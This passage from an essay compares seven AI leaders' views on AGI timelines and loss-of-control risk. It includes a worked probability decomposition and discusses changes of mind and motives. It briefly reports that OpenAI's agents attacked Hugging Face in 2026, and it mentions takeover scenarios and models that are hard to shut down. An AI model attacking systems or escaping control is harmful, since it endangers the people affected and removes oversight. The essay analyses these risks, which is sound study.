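Hassabis has refused to give a number. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he said in a December 2025 interview that the risk was above zero but that precise percentages were meaningless because nobody knows. When the forum LessWrong asked Legg in 2011 about human extinction caused by badly built AI, he put the chance of it happening within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Sutskever, Karpathy and Li don't appear to have given probabilities.

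### How differences multiply

Ng's method can also show which disagreement does most to separate two people. Take two imaginary people, one worried and one unworried, who estimate the chances of three things:

- General intelligence arrives within 20 years.
- It acts on goals of its own, if it arrives.
- Developers fail to correct those goals in time, if it has them.

The worried person's estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, and the unworried person's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.01. These numbers are invented and belong to nobody, including Amodei and Ng. The results are

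0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0004

The worried person sees an 18 per cent chance of losing control, which is 450 times the unworried person's 0.04 per cent.

Of the three questions, alignment affects the total most. If the unworried person adopted the worried person's answer on alignment and kept their own answers on the other two, the total would be 25 times as large, at 1 per cent. Changing only the answer on timing would make it 4.5 times as large, at 0.18 per cent, and changing only the answer on goals would make it 4 times as large, at 0.16 per cent.

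In percentage points, though, the two people are furthest apart on when general intelligence will arrive, with a gap of 70 points compared with 24 on alignment. If one of them adopted the other's estimate on timing, their totals would still differ by a factor of 100. Because the totals come from multiplying the estimates, ratios matter more than percentage points, and the difference between 1 and 25 per cent on alignment has a larger effect than the difference between 20 and 90 per cent on timing. With other numbers, timing could matter most.

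The conditions in the list also matter. The unworried person's 0.2 for goals is the chance that a general intelligence would have goals of its own *if* it arrives. The chance that such a system will exist within 20 years and have goals of its own is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Using 0.04 in the calculation instead of 0.2 would count their doubts about timing twice and make the total five times too low.

### Which answers go together

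Among the seven, people who expect AGI sooner tend to take loss of control more seriously. Amodei, Legg and Hassabis expect it soonest, and all three signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Ng expects it latest and considers the danger almost imaginary. This pattern makes some sense, because an early date leaves less time for alignment work. But an early date doesn't make a system more likely to form its own goals, so someone could consistently expect AGI next year and be relaxed about it. None of the seven combines those views, though that may be an accident of who is in the group.

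Sutskever and Karpathy show that someone can doubt today's models and still be seriously concerned about what comes after them, though people often treat such doubts as a reason not to worry. Sutskever doubts that scaling current methods is enough, but he thinks the missing method would produce something more powerful. Karpathy expected AGI to take a decade, but he could still imagine people gradually losing control.

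Amodei, Hassabis and Ng all think people can solve alignment, but of the three, only Ng expects the usual process of finding and fixing faults to be enough. Hassabis thinks success depends on having enough time, and Amodei thinks it depends on developers and governments making the right choices.

The leaders' views on openness are the hardest to predict from their other answers. Sutskever, Amodei and Ng have all warned about concentrated power, but Sutskever wanted to divide control inside a company, Amodei wants legal checks on companies and governments, and Ng wants open source. Karpathy worries about loss of control but prefers that users hold model weights themselves, which would make a dangerous model harder to shut down.

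Seven people are too few to establish such patterns. Six of them have given dates. If we use the middle of Sutskever's range and ignore the differences in what they were forecasting, Karpathy and Ng, whose names don't appear on the 2023 statement, have the fourth and sixth earliest dates. If signing had nothing to do with timing, two people picked at random from the six would rank at least that late in 2 of the 15 possible pairs, or 13 per cent of the time, so the pattern is quite likely to be chance. The seven have also taught, hired and argued with each other for years, so they aren't independent cases.

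Sutskever has doubts about scaling and is also concerned about AI risk, so the two can go together. The views of these seven leaders don't establish how common that combination is among AI researchers, or whether he is right.

### Who has changed their mind

Amodei has made the most consequential change. He rejected a slowdown in 2023 but asked for one in September 2026, after AI progress sped up and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He didn't say he had raised his estimate of the danger when he explained the change, and he told CNN that the risk was "not all that high", which suggests that he may not have.

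Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents between October and December 2025, after using them for his own work. His change of mind is good evidence, though only about coding agents, because he could compare their code with what he would have written himself.

Hassabis's AGI timeline has changed less than his language suggests. In December 2025, he said AGI was 5 to 10 years away, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). In January, he gave even odds of AGI by 2030. He made the two statements within two months of each other, so the difference may only be loose wording. By May, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He said that progress with agents had made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. He had also begun to say that humanity was in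 the "foothills of the singularity", and he admitted that he chose such provocative terms partly to make governments and economists take the matter seriously.

His policy position became more specific over the same months. In July, he proposed an American standards body that would test leading models before release, at first voluntarily and later as a legal requirement. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the US government's improvised action against Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". He was reacting to the lack of established rules rather than to a test result or an incident.

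In 2025, Sutskever put more weight on gradual release and withdrew his suggestion that current methods would peter out. Li's record shows no clear change on the disputed questions.

Legg and Ng have hardly changed their positions. Legg told TIME that more than two decades ago he first gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so his forecast can't be a reaction to ChatGPT or to fashion. It is hard to say what would have made him revise it, although recent progress has made it look much more plausible than it did to most researchers at the time. Constantin noted that Ng's wording had barely changed since 2023. Little had happened by 2023 to make Ng reconsider, but the incidents of 2026 tested his claim that AI systems were already good at avoiding accidental harm, and he has not published a new calculation.

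### Money, access and field of work

Ng also suspects the motives of people outside large companies. He granted in 2023 that some of the fears were sincere, but said that nonprofits raised money to fight "phantoms" and that individuals gained publicity and speaking fees. *The Psychology of AI Doom* (Ng, 2025) adds that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger of their technology to interest investors. The timing of Anthropic's warnings has encouraged this suspicion. Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger publicly gave his estimate of the risk in September 2026, some people took it for "fear marketing" because the company was weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

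The same charge can be made against Ng. His companies teach AI skills and start AI businesses, so heavier regulation and widespread fear of AI would both hurt them. He told the Senate forum that worries about extinction were discouraging students from entering the field. That may well be a loss to society, but it is also bad for his business of selling courses. Li has a financial interest too, since she runs a company that builds AI models.

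The order of events counts against commercial interest as the main explanation for their views. Legg made his forecast before he co-founded DeepMind, and Amodei was working on AI safety about five years before Anthropic existed. Ng was dismissing the fear of evil AI in 2015, when he worked for a large company of the kind he now accuses of wanting to shut out rivals. Their views probably influenced which companies they started at least as much as the reverse. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has no AI company of his own to promote, puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, close to Amodei's old range.

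Self-interest is also a weak explanation for a statement about AI risk, because it could lead to either an alarming one or a mild one. A company could exaggerate the danger to make its product look powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that executives tone down their fears in public to sound sensible. Alberto found that readings of Amodei's September essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that after Amodei's November essay, congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

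The leaders' positions on openness match their interests more closely. Amodei's company sells access to closed models. Ng's start-ups benefit from cheap models that anyone can build on, and Li's university needs open models for research. Karpathy praised user-owned weights in 2024, two years before he joined Anthropic, so a change of view now would be notable.

Karpathy instead attributes disagreements about what AI can do to people using very different systems. The table fits this fairly well. Amodei, Hassabis and Legg have headed leading laboratories and expect AGI early, while Ng, who doesn't work at one, expects it late. Karpathy changed his own mind after using better agents, although anyone could buy them and he had not yet joined Anthropic.

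Access to unreleased models explains opinions about current abilities better than opinions about danger. A researcher who watches an unreleased model prove a theorem learns what it can do, but not whether its successors will form goals of their own. In May 2023, Sutskever and Karpathy both worked at OpenAI. Sutskever signed the statement on extinction, and Karpathy's name isn't among those displayed. That is only weak evidence that they disagreed, but if they did, different access to models probably wasn't the cause. Ng is also familiar with current tools, since he teaches people to build agents.

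People's fields of work seem to influence which arguments they find natural. Li studies vision and thinks models need a better grasp of space. Hassabis studied memory as a neuroscientist and lists better memory among the things models lack. Karpathy worked on self-driving cars and talks about reliability. But a person's field doesn't determine their conclusions. Sutskever is now the best-known doubter of scaling among the seven, though he did as much as anyone to show what larger networks could do.

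These explanations are hard to separate because they usually apply to the same people. Someone who runs a leading laboratory has a financial stake in it, sees its unreleased models and spends all day working on them. Even Karpathy's move to Anthropic changed both his employer and his access at once, so if his views later changed, it would be unclear which was responsible. Studying outside evaluators who see unreleased models but own no shares in the developer would be a better test, especially if some began as sceptics and all answered the same five questions before and after getting access.
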